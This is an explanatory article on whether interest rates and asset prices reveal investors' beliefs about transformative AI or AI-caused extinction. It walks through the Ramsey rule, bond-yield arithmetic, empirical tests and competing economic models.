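# Do financial markets price in the risk of transformative AI?

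## What it means for a price to contain a belief about AI

Economists often use the prices of bonds, stocks, options and bets to estimate what investors expect. When a drug company's shares jump on the day of a trial result, for example, economists infer that investors now expect larger sales. Since 2023 a small group of economists has used the same method to find out whether market prices reflect any probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world economy or end human life.

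The question arises because people who build AI and people who invest in it talk about it so differently. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher who replied gave a 10% chance that human-level AI ends in extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to the same paper, economists are on average more sceptical of both the danger and the promised growth.

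Professional investors mostly discuss revenue. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published the same week as Hubinger's warning, an analyst at the rating agency S&P said the end of civilisation does not necessarily come up in his meetings. Neither side's statements are strong evidence, because critics suspect the developers of exaggerating to raise their valuations, as VandeHei and Allen note, and an analyst's job is to judge a company's finances. Prices offer a different kind of evidence, since a person who trades on a belief stands to lose money if it is wrong.

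### Transformative AI and its two extremes

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky informally defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues split this into two definitions precise enough to model. They define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes global GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

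Growth of 30% a year is roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. Chow and colleagues treat the 30% figure as a rough approximation because nothing like it has ever happened. For bad outcomes, researchers also use the term "existential risk", which is broader than extinction and includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

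AI could also fall between these extremes, making its developers very rich and adding a point or two to growth without being transformative in this sense. High prices for AI stocks are therefore weak evidence that markets expect transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) similarly points out that enthusiasm for AI may reflect a belief in profit opportunities that never turn into widespread or lasting prosperity. In a podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said he finds a boom like that of the late 1990s quite plausible. He would find growth of 5% a year astounding, but he thinks even that would be hard to detect in interest rates.

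### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

Much of the debate concerns government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI companies. A bond is a loan that the lender can resell. Suppose a bond that pays $105 in one year sells today for $100. Its yield, the annual return a buyer earns by holding it to maturity, is 5%. If buyers bid the price up to $102, the payment is still $105, so the yield falls to about 3%. Because the payment is fixed, price and yield always move in opposite directions.

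Inflation reduces that return. If consumer prices rise by 3% over the year, the $105 from the bond bought at its original price of $100 will buy about as much as $102 buys today. The real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, is therefore about 2%. Buyers of ordinary bonds have to guess future inflation, but the government raises the payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in line with consumer prices, so the yield on TIPS is itself a real interest rate. It is a slightly imprecise measure because the yield also includes some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly, but economists who use it don't have to estimate how much inflation investors expected.

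A bond that matures next year carries almost no information about 2050. The US government also sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) that mature in thirty years, and their prices are very sensitive to real interest rates. A promise of $100 in today's purchasing power, thirty years from now, costs about $55 when the real interest rate is 2% and about $23 when it is 5%. Anyone who foresaw a rise from 2% to 5% could make a lot of money by betting against long bonds.

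### Efficient markets

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, the price of a security already incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on what everyone can read. Traders bring this about by trying to profit from prices they think are wrong. A trader who thinks a bond is too expensive sells it, which lowers the price, and she stops once the price matches her estimate. When economists write that "the market expects" something, they mean that people act on their expectations and their trading moves the price.

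Public information here includes news reports, published forecasts of AI progress, the warnings of people like Hubinger, and anything a clever reader could work out from them. In the 2023 post that began this debate, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish retell a story about Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, while the shares of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat. Alchian correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium, which no official had disclosed. Most shareholders presumably knew nothing about bomb design, but a few people who knew or guessed, and had money to trade with, were enough to move the price.

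Under the efficient market hypothesis, a price can still turn out to be wrong. Chow and colleagues call the current price of a security "almost certainly wrong", but claim that nobody can tell from public information whether it is too high or too low.

### Why a price is not a probability

Even in a perfectly efficient market, nobody can read a probability directly from a price, because a dollar is worth more in some possible futures than in others. Economists account for this with the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world, before adjusting for how likely that state is. The factor is high in states where people will be poor, since an extra dollar then pays for food or rent, and low in states where they will be rich.

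The price of a claim that pays only in a particular AI scenario may even be zero. Finance theory normally rules this out, because investors would take as many free claims as they could if those claims sometimes paid. But Andrews and Farboodi identify two AI scenarios in which this argument fails. After extinction, no investor is left to value a payment. In a post-scarcity economy, everyone can already consume without limit, so another payment adds nothing.

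An asset's price is the sum, over all possible states, of its payment in each state times the state's probability and the stochastic discount factor in that state. Suppose all investors agree that next year has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being extreme. If the discount factor in the ordinary state is 0.98, a ticket that pays $1 only in that state costs 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2 cents. The price of a ticket that pays $1 only in the extreme state depends on what kind of extreme investors have in mind.

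| Extreme outcome, 10% likely | Stochastic discount factor | Price of the ticket on it | Risk-neutral probability | Price of both tickets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.20 | 2.0 cents | 2.2% | 90.2 cents |
| Depression | 2.00 | 20.0 cents | 18.5% | 108.2 cents |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 cents | 0% | 88.2 cents |

The risk-neutral probability is the second ticket's share of the combined price of the two. An observer would infer this probability by assuming that investors value a dollar equally in every state. Investors believe the chance is 10% in every case, but the observer would infer 2% for the boom and 18% for the depression. For extinction, the observer would infer zero however likely investors thought it was, because a ticket that pays only after investors are dead is worthless to them.

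The last column is more informative. Together the two tickets pay $1 for certain, so they amount to a bond. If investors were sure of an ordinary year, the bond would cost 98 cents. The prospect of a boom or of extinction makes it cheaper, which raises its yield, and the prospect of a depression that people survive makes it more expensive. (The effects look enormous because the example puts a 10% chance into a single year.) A bond price can therefore reflect the risk of extinction, even though no one could usefully sell a ticket on it, but the price alone doesn't show whether investors fear extinction or expect a boom.

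Andrews and Farboodi derive a further limit from the same arithmetic. If investors come to think it more likely that money will be worthless by some future date, and nothing else in their outlook changes, the prices of any two assets that pay out on that date fall by the same proportion. The ratio between the prices does not change, so comparing them reveals nothing about that probability. Learning about it requires comparing money in the future with money today, which is what an interest rate does.

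Inferring a belief from a price requires an assumption about how much investors value money in each state. Stocks require another assumption because share prices can move with expected profits as well as with the discount factor. Economists studying AI have turned to bonds mainly because a bond's payments are fixed in advance.

### Tail risk, uncertainty and black swans

All this assumes that investors have a probability in mind, but for an event like transformative AI they may not. People who complain that markets "can't price" such an event conflate several different difficulties.

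A tail risk is an extreme, unlikely outcome with a large effect. Insurers routinely cover such risks. For example, they can apply statistical methods to records of past floods to estimate the probability of a flood larger than any yet observed. The estimate may be rough, but an insurer can calculate a premium from it.

Some dangers have no past records from which to estimate their probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, to which no one can attach a number. Transformative AI is closer to Knight's uncertainty than to the flood risk that an insurer prices. Forecasters do publish numbers, but these are very spread out. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, as Chow and colleagues summarise it, gave a 10% probability of transformative AI before 2030 and a 20% probability that it would not arrive until after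 2100. A trader cannot check such figures against earlier cases. She may adopt one anyway, demand a wide margin to cover her ignorance, or ignore the subject, and the price will then reflect her attitude to uncertainty as much as any view about AI.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, uses the term "black swan" for an event that has an extreme effect, that lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it, and that people explain afterwards as though it had been foreseeable. Transformative AI does not fit this definition, since researchers have surveyed one another about it, economists have modelled it, and newspapers report the warnings. Taleb similarly declined to call the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan because people had every reason to expect a global pandemic sooner or later.

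But Taleb also holds that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In his example, slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. A trader whose model rests on fifty years of growth and interest-rate data may give both 30% growth and human extinction a probability of zero, whatever she has read in the newspaper. If traders like her set the price, it contains no belief about transformative AI, but from the outside it looks the same as a price set by traders who considered transformative AI and judged it unlikely.

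### How the debate began

The argument over AI and interest rates dates from 10 January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis) on the Effective Altruism Forum. They started from the premise that either explosive growth or looming extinction would give people less reason to save, and so would raise long-term real interest rates. But the 30-year real rate in the United States had ended 2022 at only 1.6%.

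Chow and colleagues saw two ways to read this. If markets gather information well, transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, and people who expect it sooner should revise their timelines. Alternatively, markets are badly mistaken about how soon it will come, in which case real rates are too low and people who know better can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. The paper put the money at stake in US government bonds alone at about $1 trillion. Chow and colleagues leaned towards trusting the market, but described their argument as one model to weigh among others.

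The post became an academic paper later in 2023. By August 2026, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) had cited a newer version in a study that also notes a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI and interest rates. Yields rose over the same period. In his Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years, but thought it was still far below where it would be if investors shared the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco.

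Besides long timelines and mistaken markets, a third possibility is a flaw in the theory that the prospect of transformative AI, good or bad, pushes real interest rates up. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient-market hypothesis, pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test the hypothesis in isolation, because calling a price wrong requires a theory of what the right price would be.

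## Why both rapid growth and extinction should raise interest rates

The theory that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on starts with how people decide whether to save. Most people prefer a steady standard of living to having plenty now and little later, so a student who expects a good salary borrows, and a worker who expects a small pension saves. Economists call this consumption smoothing.

Suppose everyone expects to be ten times richer in ten years. A person who saves a dollar gives it up while she is poorer and gets it back when she needs it much less. People therefore save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend. If people instead expect humanity to be extinct in ten years, they also save less, because they don't expect to be alive to spend the savings, and rates again rise. This is why Chow and colleagues expect either prospect to raise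 long-term real rates.

If AI makes investment more profitable, companies also want to borrow more, which pushes rates up further. In a February 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he expected AI to increase the demand for capital while households saved less in anticipation of higher wages (quoted in Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*). Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a model in June 2026. In their transformative scenario, the real rate rises because capital becomes more productive, but in another scenario it ends up lower because displaced workers stop buying.

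The argument holds whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly. In either case, the yield on a thirty-year bond should rise, provided that AI makes people rich or drives them extinct within thirty years.

The prediction that faster growth raises real interest rates holds only over long horizons. When a central bank raises its interest rate, prices and wages take time to adjust, so the real rate rises too and people spend less. High real rates therefore tend to slow growth over a year or two. Over decades, prices and wages adjust, and the main effect is that of growth on interest rates. A test that mixes short-term and long-term rates can easily get the wrong sign for the relationship.

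### The Ramsey rule

This argument uses the Ramsey rule, a formula for the interest rate at which a person would be indifferent between spending a little more today and lending the money for a year.

Let C₀ be her consumption this year and C₁ her consumption next year. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−γ), which falls as people get richer. The number γ, known as risk aversion, sets how fast it falls. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

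Lending one unit today therefore costs her C₀^(−γ). At a real interest rate r, compounded continuously, she gets back e^r units in a year, and each is worth C₁^(−γ) to her then. She discounts this benefit by e^(−ρ) because she is impatient, and by e^(−δ) because humanity may not survive the year, where δ is the annual extinction probability. She is indifferent when cost and benefit are equal:

1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

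Here E means the average over all possible futures. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average works out as e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for r gives the Ramsey rule with extinction and uncertainty:

**r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²**

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus the annual probability of extinction, plus risk aversion times average growth, minus a term for precautionary saving. People save as a precaution because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps, so they want a larger reserve when the future is less certain.

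Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and γ at 1, and assume people know future growth with certainty. A rise in growth from 2% to 30% then raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. In the data they examined, real rates had never exceeded 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ and adds a case with extinction risk.

| What people expect | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
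| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 1% chance of extinction each year | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The effect of growth on interest rates depends heavily on γ, and economists disagree about γ's value. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate, regardless of γ.

Precautionary saving hardly matters in ordinary times. With γ at 1 and a standard deviation of annual growth of 2 percentage points, it lowers the interest rate by 0.02 percentage points. Uncertainty would bring the rate in the boom back from 31% to 3% only if the standard deviation were about 75 percentage points. But the formula assumes that growth is normally distributed, which gives very little weight to extremes. If people feared that AI would impoverish them but not kill them, they would save more than the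 formula implies.

The calculation also takes the path of consumption as given. But people who decide that saving is pointless will spend more today, so consumption will grow more slowly from a higher starting point. Slower growth lowers γμ and offsets part of the rise in rates.

### How far other models agree

Real people differ from the saver in this derivation, who lives forever and stands for the whole economy. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues went through the other main kinds of interest-rate model. Where households can't insure their incomes, they save more as a precaution, so the interest rate is lower at every growth rate. In the simplest such model, an extra point of growth still raises the interest rate by as much as in the Ramsey rule. Faster growth also raises the rate in models where young and old generations overlap. This holds even if households never think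 about AI, as long as traders in financial markets do.

Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of death raises the real rate in all of these models. Growth raises it only if growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable. That might not happen if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps creating new goods worth buying. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

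Inequality is a more practical worry, because if only a small elite in Silicon Valley expects to become rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues argued in their original post that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices because they have more money to trade with, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. The economist Caleb Maresca disagrees. In his model, interest rates fall while growth accelerates (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

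### When the outcome is only possible

The interest rate would be 31% if everyone were sure of explosive growth. Most investors who take transformative AI seriously see it as only a possibility, which affects long-term yields much less.

Consider a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in h years. In an ordinary future with a yield of y, it is worth e^(−yh) dollars today. Suppose there is a probability p that money will be worthless by the time the bond pays, because everyone is dead or has all they could want. The bond's price is the average over the two futures:

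price = (1 − p) × e^(−yh) + p × 0

Converting this price back into a yield gives y − ln(1 − p)/h. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/h. This is the most the extreme scenario can add. If money keeps some of its value in that scenario, the bond is worth more and its yield rises by less.

| Probability that money is worthless when the bond pays | Most it can add to a 10-year yield | Most it can add to a 30-year yield |
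|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 basis points | 3 basis points |
| 5% | 51 | 17 |
| 10% | 105 | 35 |
| 25% | 288 | 96 |
| 50% | 693 | 231 |

The increases in thirty-year rates are small because the compensation for a single possible loss is spread over thirty years. A 10% chance of getting nothing lowers a bond's price by 10%, which raises the annual yield on a thirty-year bond by only about a third of a percentage point.

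A bond's price today is the probability-weighted average of its values in the possible futures, so its yield is generally not the average of the interest rates in those futures. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an ordinary future with a 3% rate and a 10% chance of a boom with a 31% rate that starts now and lasts thirty years. In the boom, a promise of $1 in thirty years is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today, so nearly all the bond's value comes from the ordinary future. Its yield is therefore only about 3.35%, compared with an average rate of 5.8%.

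A later boom gives almost the same result. Suppose growth stays at 2% for twenty years and then jumps to 30% for ten. The thirty-year yield would be 12.3% if investors were certain of this, but only 3.33%, or 33 basis points above normal, if they thought it 10% likely.

How much extinction risk raises yields at each maturity depends on when investors expect the danger. Suppose they put the chance of extinction at 10% over the next decade, the lower end of the range Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026, and at zero after that. Ten-year yields would rise by 105 basis points and thirty-year yields by 35. If they instead expected a constant risk of 1% a year, or about 26% over thirty years, yields would rise by about 100 basis points at every maturity.

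Low long-term yields are therefore good evidence against a confident and widely shared belief in transformative AI. If investors saw an even chance that money would be worthless within thirty years, thirty-year yields could be as much as 2.3 percentage points higher, which would be hard to miss. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median arrival date of 2050. If an investor in early 2023 accepted that forecast and expected money to lose its value as soon as transformative AI arrived, the formula would add as much as 2.6 points to the yield on a bond maturing in 2050. Chow and colleagues put Cotra's probabilities into a growth model and also concluded that they implied substantially higher rates than those of the time.

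But low yields can't rule out that investors see a tail risk. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would add about a third of a percentage point to a thirty-year yield, and a 1% chance, which most people would consider alarming, would add 3 basis points. Nobody knows what the yield would have been without AI precisely enough to detect even the larger effect. Christensen and Rudebusch note that many estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They looked for an explanation in news about government deficits, AI and monetary policy, and could not account for most of the increase.

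### Whether growth has raised real rates in the past

The Ramsey rule describes how people would behave if they planned carefully, so Chow and colleagues also looked for the link between growth and interest rates in historical data. They started with inflation-linked bonds from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. For each year they compared the real rate in December with the country's average growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. Higher real rates came before faster growth.

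This is weak evidence on its own, as Chow and colleagues acknowledged. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than dots. Ageing populations and longer retirements were also changing real rates during these decades.

The November 2023 paper added a larger test, comparing ten-year real rates with growth forecasts from the firm Consensus Economics. The firm regularly asks professional forecasters what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years, and its data cover 89 countries. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues used the yields on those bonds as real rates. To cover more countries, they also subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They adjusted both measures for the risk of government default,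 using the price of insurance against it.

The table shows the increase in the real rate, in percentage points, associated with an extra percentage point of expected growth. Each range covers two regressions, one using GDP forecasts and one using consumption forecasts.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
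| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes more than those of levels, because errors in measuring default risk distort the levels. In the regressions on changes, however, expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates.

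If the Ramsey rule is right, these numbers are estimates of γ, and their average is about 0.5, half the value in the example that produced a 31% interest rate. With γ at 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points instead of 28. Even this figure is an enormous extrapolation, because Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out noisy observations. The data show only how interest rates respond to small changes in expected growth, so estimates for larger changes rely on the theory.

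Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies that report a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates, including one that uses records going back to the fourteenth century. Chow and colleagues blame the way such studies measure real rates. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to estimate what inflation people expected, and they usually extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have produced a US inflation forecast of 3.7% for the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds were also risky. Measured real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would default.

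These criticisms are reasonable, but better measurement doesn't establish what causes what. Forecasters may raise their growth forecasts because they see interest rates rising, or a third factor may move both. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with patents. An unexpectedly valuable patent should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, so if real rates rise after such patents, higher expected growth is probably the cause. The November 2023 paper states that announcements of new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates, but it gives no estimates to support this, and its short section on the test ends with "In progress".

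The paper has since narrowed. The 2023 version referred to asset pricing in its title and discussed shares, land and commodities as well as bonds. The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, concentrated on interest rates and still claimed that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. The June 2026 version, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, keeps the central argument that growth and extinction risk both raise real rates, while uncertainty can lower them. They describe its evidence as a correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. An appendix to the 2026 version covers models in which expected growth leaves real rates unchanged or lowers them, including the cases of status and new goods that were in the main text in 2023.

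### Whether people who expect to die save less

No one can run a similar regression for extinction, because there is no record of how likely it was in each year. Chow and colleagues searched the literature for their original post and found essentially no evidence on how real interest rates respond to existential risk, so they relied on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy.

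When a new AIDS treatment reached some areas of Malawi before others, people in the areas that had it saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues adds a study of Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell steeply between 1946 and 1953. Each extra year of life expectancy went with a 3% increase in years of schooling.

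These studies make it plausible that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They are less informative about how strongly people would react to a threat to everyone. The reaction could be larger, because a dying parent may keep saving for her children, and extinction would remove that motive too. It could also be smaller, because people with Huntington's disease are nearly certain of their prognosis, and some may leave college because they are ill rather than because they expect to die early. The people in these studies were also too few to affect interest rates.

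Fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel, and several researchers studied its effect on saving during the Cold War. Chow and colleagues have described this research in contradictory ways. In January 2023 they wrote that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In November they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate, citing among others a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod. The January description is probably right, since Russett and Slemrod called their article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The mix-up may come from the Doomsday Clock, which some of the studies used to measure danger. The clock shows fewer minutes to midnight when the danger is greater, so if people save less when there are fewer minutes left, they save less when the danger is greater. Slemrod also found some evidence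 that, among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those whose citizens were more afraid of nuclear war saved less.

Even so, these correlations come from small samples, and many people would survive a nuclear war. People who fear a disaster they might survive have a reason to save more, because they may badly need the savings afterward.

A more basic objection is that people who fear extinction may not save less, even though the theory assumes they will. Savings are useful only if humanity survives, but anyone who has spent everything will then be poor, so a sensible person might plan for survival and ignore the other possibility.

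The Ramsey rule already allows for part of this, because a saver in the model who thinks extinction is possible still saves. Suppose a person has $100 to divide between this year and next, earns no interest, has no preference for spending sooner, and has a γ of 1. If she is sure she will survive, she saves $50. She saves $47 if she sees a 10% chance that everyone will die before next year, and $33 if she sees a 50% chance. Someone who ignored the danger would still save $50, less than $3 more than she saves at a 10% risk, so it would be difficult to tell from real investors' behaviour whether they take such a risk into account.

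The difference matters for interest rates, though. If most investors plan only for futures in which they survive, δ drops out of the Ramsey rule, and yields will not rise however dangerous those investors believe AI to be. Such investors may also gain influence over prices with time, because as long as the world doesn't end, people who run down their savings because they expect extinction lose wealth relative to people who keep saving. The growth argument does not have this weakness, because people who expect a boom also expect to be alive to benefit from it.

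## How markets could expect transformative AI while interest rates stay flat or fall

People who expect to live through an AI boom may not expect to gain from it. The simple form of the Ramsey rule treats the economy as a single saver, so any growth from AI goes to the same person who buys the bonds. Several economists have recently dropped this assumption, or others like it, and in some of their models real interest rates stay flat or fall as growth accelerates. One reason they looked for such models is that Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around the release dates of new AI models, whereas the standard theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them.

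If one of these models is right, investors could firmly expect transformative AI even when yields are low, and the argument Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made in 2023 is much weaker. But the models rest on very different assumptions, and some can explain only small movements in yields.

### Workers who can hold only safe assets

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, gives the largest estimates. According to the abstract of his 2026 paper, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, AI that can do most human work would raise growth from 2% to 11% a year. Yet the risk-free rate, the interest rate on a loan with no chance of default, would fall to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, would rise from 6% to over 20%.

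Maresca gets this result by dividing people into shareholders, who gain as AI raises profits, and workers, who live on wages and can save only in safe assets. When workers expect AI to take over their jobs, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in the Blockworks newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*), and their extra savings push down the safe rate.

The Ramsey rule can still describe these workers if it uses the growth of their own consumption. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, as before, a worker who expects her consumption to fall by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows. If γ is 2, she will accept a real rate of minus 1%.

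Shareholders could borrow from the workers at almost no cost to buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. A premium of over 20% implies that they find shares too risky to do this on a large scale. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, which models falling real rates without AI, suggests why. As fewer people own the economy's capital, those owners carry more debt and more fixed wage costs relative to their profits, so their consumption varies more, which gives them a reason to want safe assets too.

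Maresca's result depends on workers being unable to buy shares. This roughly matches what they own, since the wealthiest 10% of American households hold almost 90% of shares and mutual funds, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. But many workers can buy an index fund, and those who expected to lose their wages to AI would have a strong reason to do so.

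Households also do not seem to be saving out of fear. Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention, and in August 2026 it was near historic lows. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, doubts that many people connect forecasts about AI with their own future income. The bond investor PIMCO nevertheless considers precautionary saving a plausible reason for falling yields. It argues that the technology boom of the late 1990s raised incomes widely, but it reads current share prices as a sign that a narrow group will capture most of the gains from AI.

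Long-term yields depend on the interest rates traders expect later, so expected saving could hold them down even though the saving rate is low now. A trader who thinks frightened workers will save heavily in the 2030s will pay more today for a bond that matures in 2040. But even in Maresca's model, the effect on bond yields is "negative and muted for all maturities", so the model is better at explaining why yields have not risen than why they might fall a lot.

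### A race to own capital

In an earlier paper, Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, allows every household to buy capital. On the day transformative AI arrives, AI replaces all human labour, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to

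(its capital ÷ average capital)^λ

where λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, Maresca's baseline, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

A simplified example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the average household owns $300,000 of capital, and the right to collect the wages that AI will take over is worth $900,000 per household. With λ at 1, each extra $1,000 of capital then brings an extra $3,000 of AI labour when the technology arrives. If the chance of arrival is 3% a year, that prospect is worth about $90 a year, or 9% of the $1,000. A bond brings no such claim, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate is about nine percentage points above the ordinary return on capital. (The example ignores differences in how much people value money before and after AI arrives.)

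Maresca's full model takes its arrival dates for transformative AI from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year after arrival. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. As households accumulate capital, its productive return falls, but the race to accumulate more keeps interest rates high. Nobody's share of the total changes, because everyone cuts consumption to get ahead of everyone else.

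The model holds the total amount of labour constant, so one household can gain AI labour only at another's expense. Maresca assumes this to separate redistribution from growth, but he acknowledges that companies might be able to build more AI labour, as they build machines. In that case, households could still invest in new data centres later, and owning capital at a particular time would matter less. He also notes that the average household probably doesn't share the forecasts he uses.

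According to Blockworks, Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what workers who fear being replaced can buy. Interest rates rise if workers can buy a stake in the technology that replaces them, because they then want capital instead of bonds. If they can't, they buy bonds, and rates fall.

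### The savings of the wealthy

Rates could also fall without anyone becoming poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than other households, so if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, total saving may rise and push rates down. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, builds a model on this idea in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026).

In the model, companies use AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, to do work that people used to do. Income shifts towards the owners, who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Let W be their wealth, ρ their impatience and θ the strength of their desire for wealth. In the long run, the real interest rate is

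R = ρ / (1 + θW)

If θ is 0, the interest rate equals ρ however rich the owners become. If θ is positive, greater wealth lowers the rate. With ρ at 4%, for example, the rate is 2% when θW is 1, and falls to 1% if wealth then triples. Caballero does not calibrate his model to real data, so these numbers only illustrate the formula and are not estimates of how far rates would fall.

In one model, the economy can settle in either of two long-run states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. Starting from little capital, it can reach the high-capital state only if investors overvalue capital for a while, because high share prices encourage companies to invest. If the optimism ends before companies have installed enough capital, the economy falls back. If it ends later, share prices drop but the capital remains, and interest rates settle at a lower level. Wages are higher in this state,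 although workers' share of income is smaller, whereas in Maresca's 2026 model workers fear losing their wages altogether.

Interest rates rise during the boom because companies want to invest so much. Investors who expected this sequence would therefore predict higher rates in the near future and lower rates later. Forward rates, the interest rates that bond prices imply for loans starting at a future date, would reflect these predictions. Caballero suggests that long-term yields fall when companies release new AI models because investors learn that the distant future will have more capital, and so lower rates.

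In this model, growth still raises interest rates while it lasts. With γ equal to 1, as Caballero assumes, the interest rate at any moment equals ρ, minus θ times the owners' consumption, plus the growth rate of that consumption. Consumption growth is zero in both long-run states, so the model applies to an economy that becomes much richer and then levels off. If the economy kept growing by 30% a year, the growth term would add 30 percentage points to the interest rate, and the owners' desire for wealth would have to be extremely strong to offset it.

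The wealthy also need assets to buy with their savings. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) compare how much people want to save with the total value of government debt, private capital and claims on future profits. They estimate that, at unchanged interest rates, demand for US assets has grown by 390% of GDP since 1950, while supply has grown by 30%. The average real return on those assets fell by about two percentage points, to 4.2% in 2024. Rising inequality was one of several causes, which supports Caballero's mechanism.

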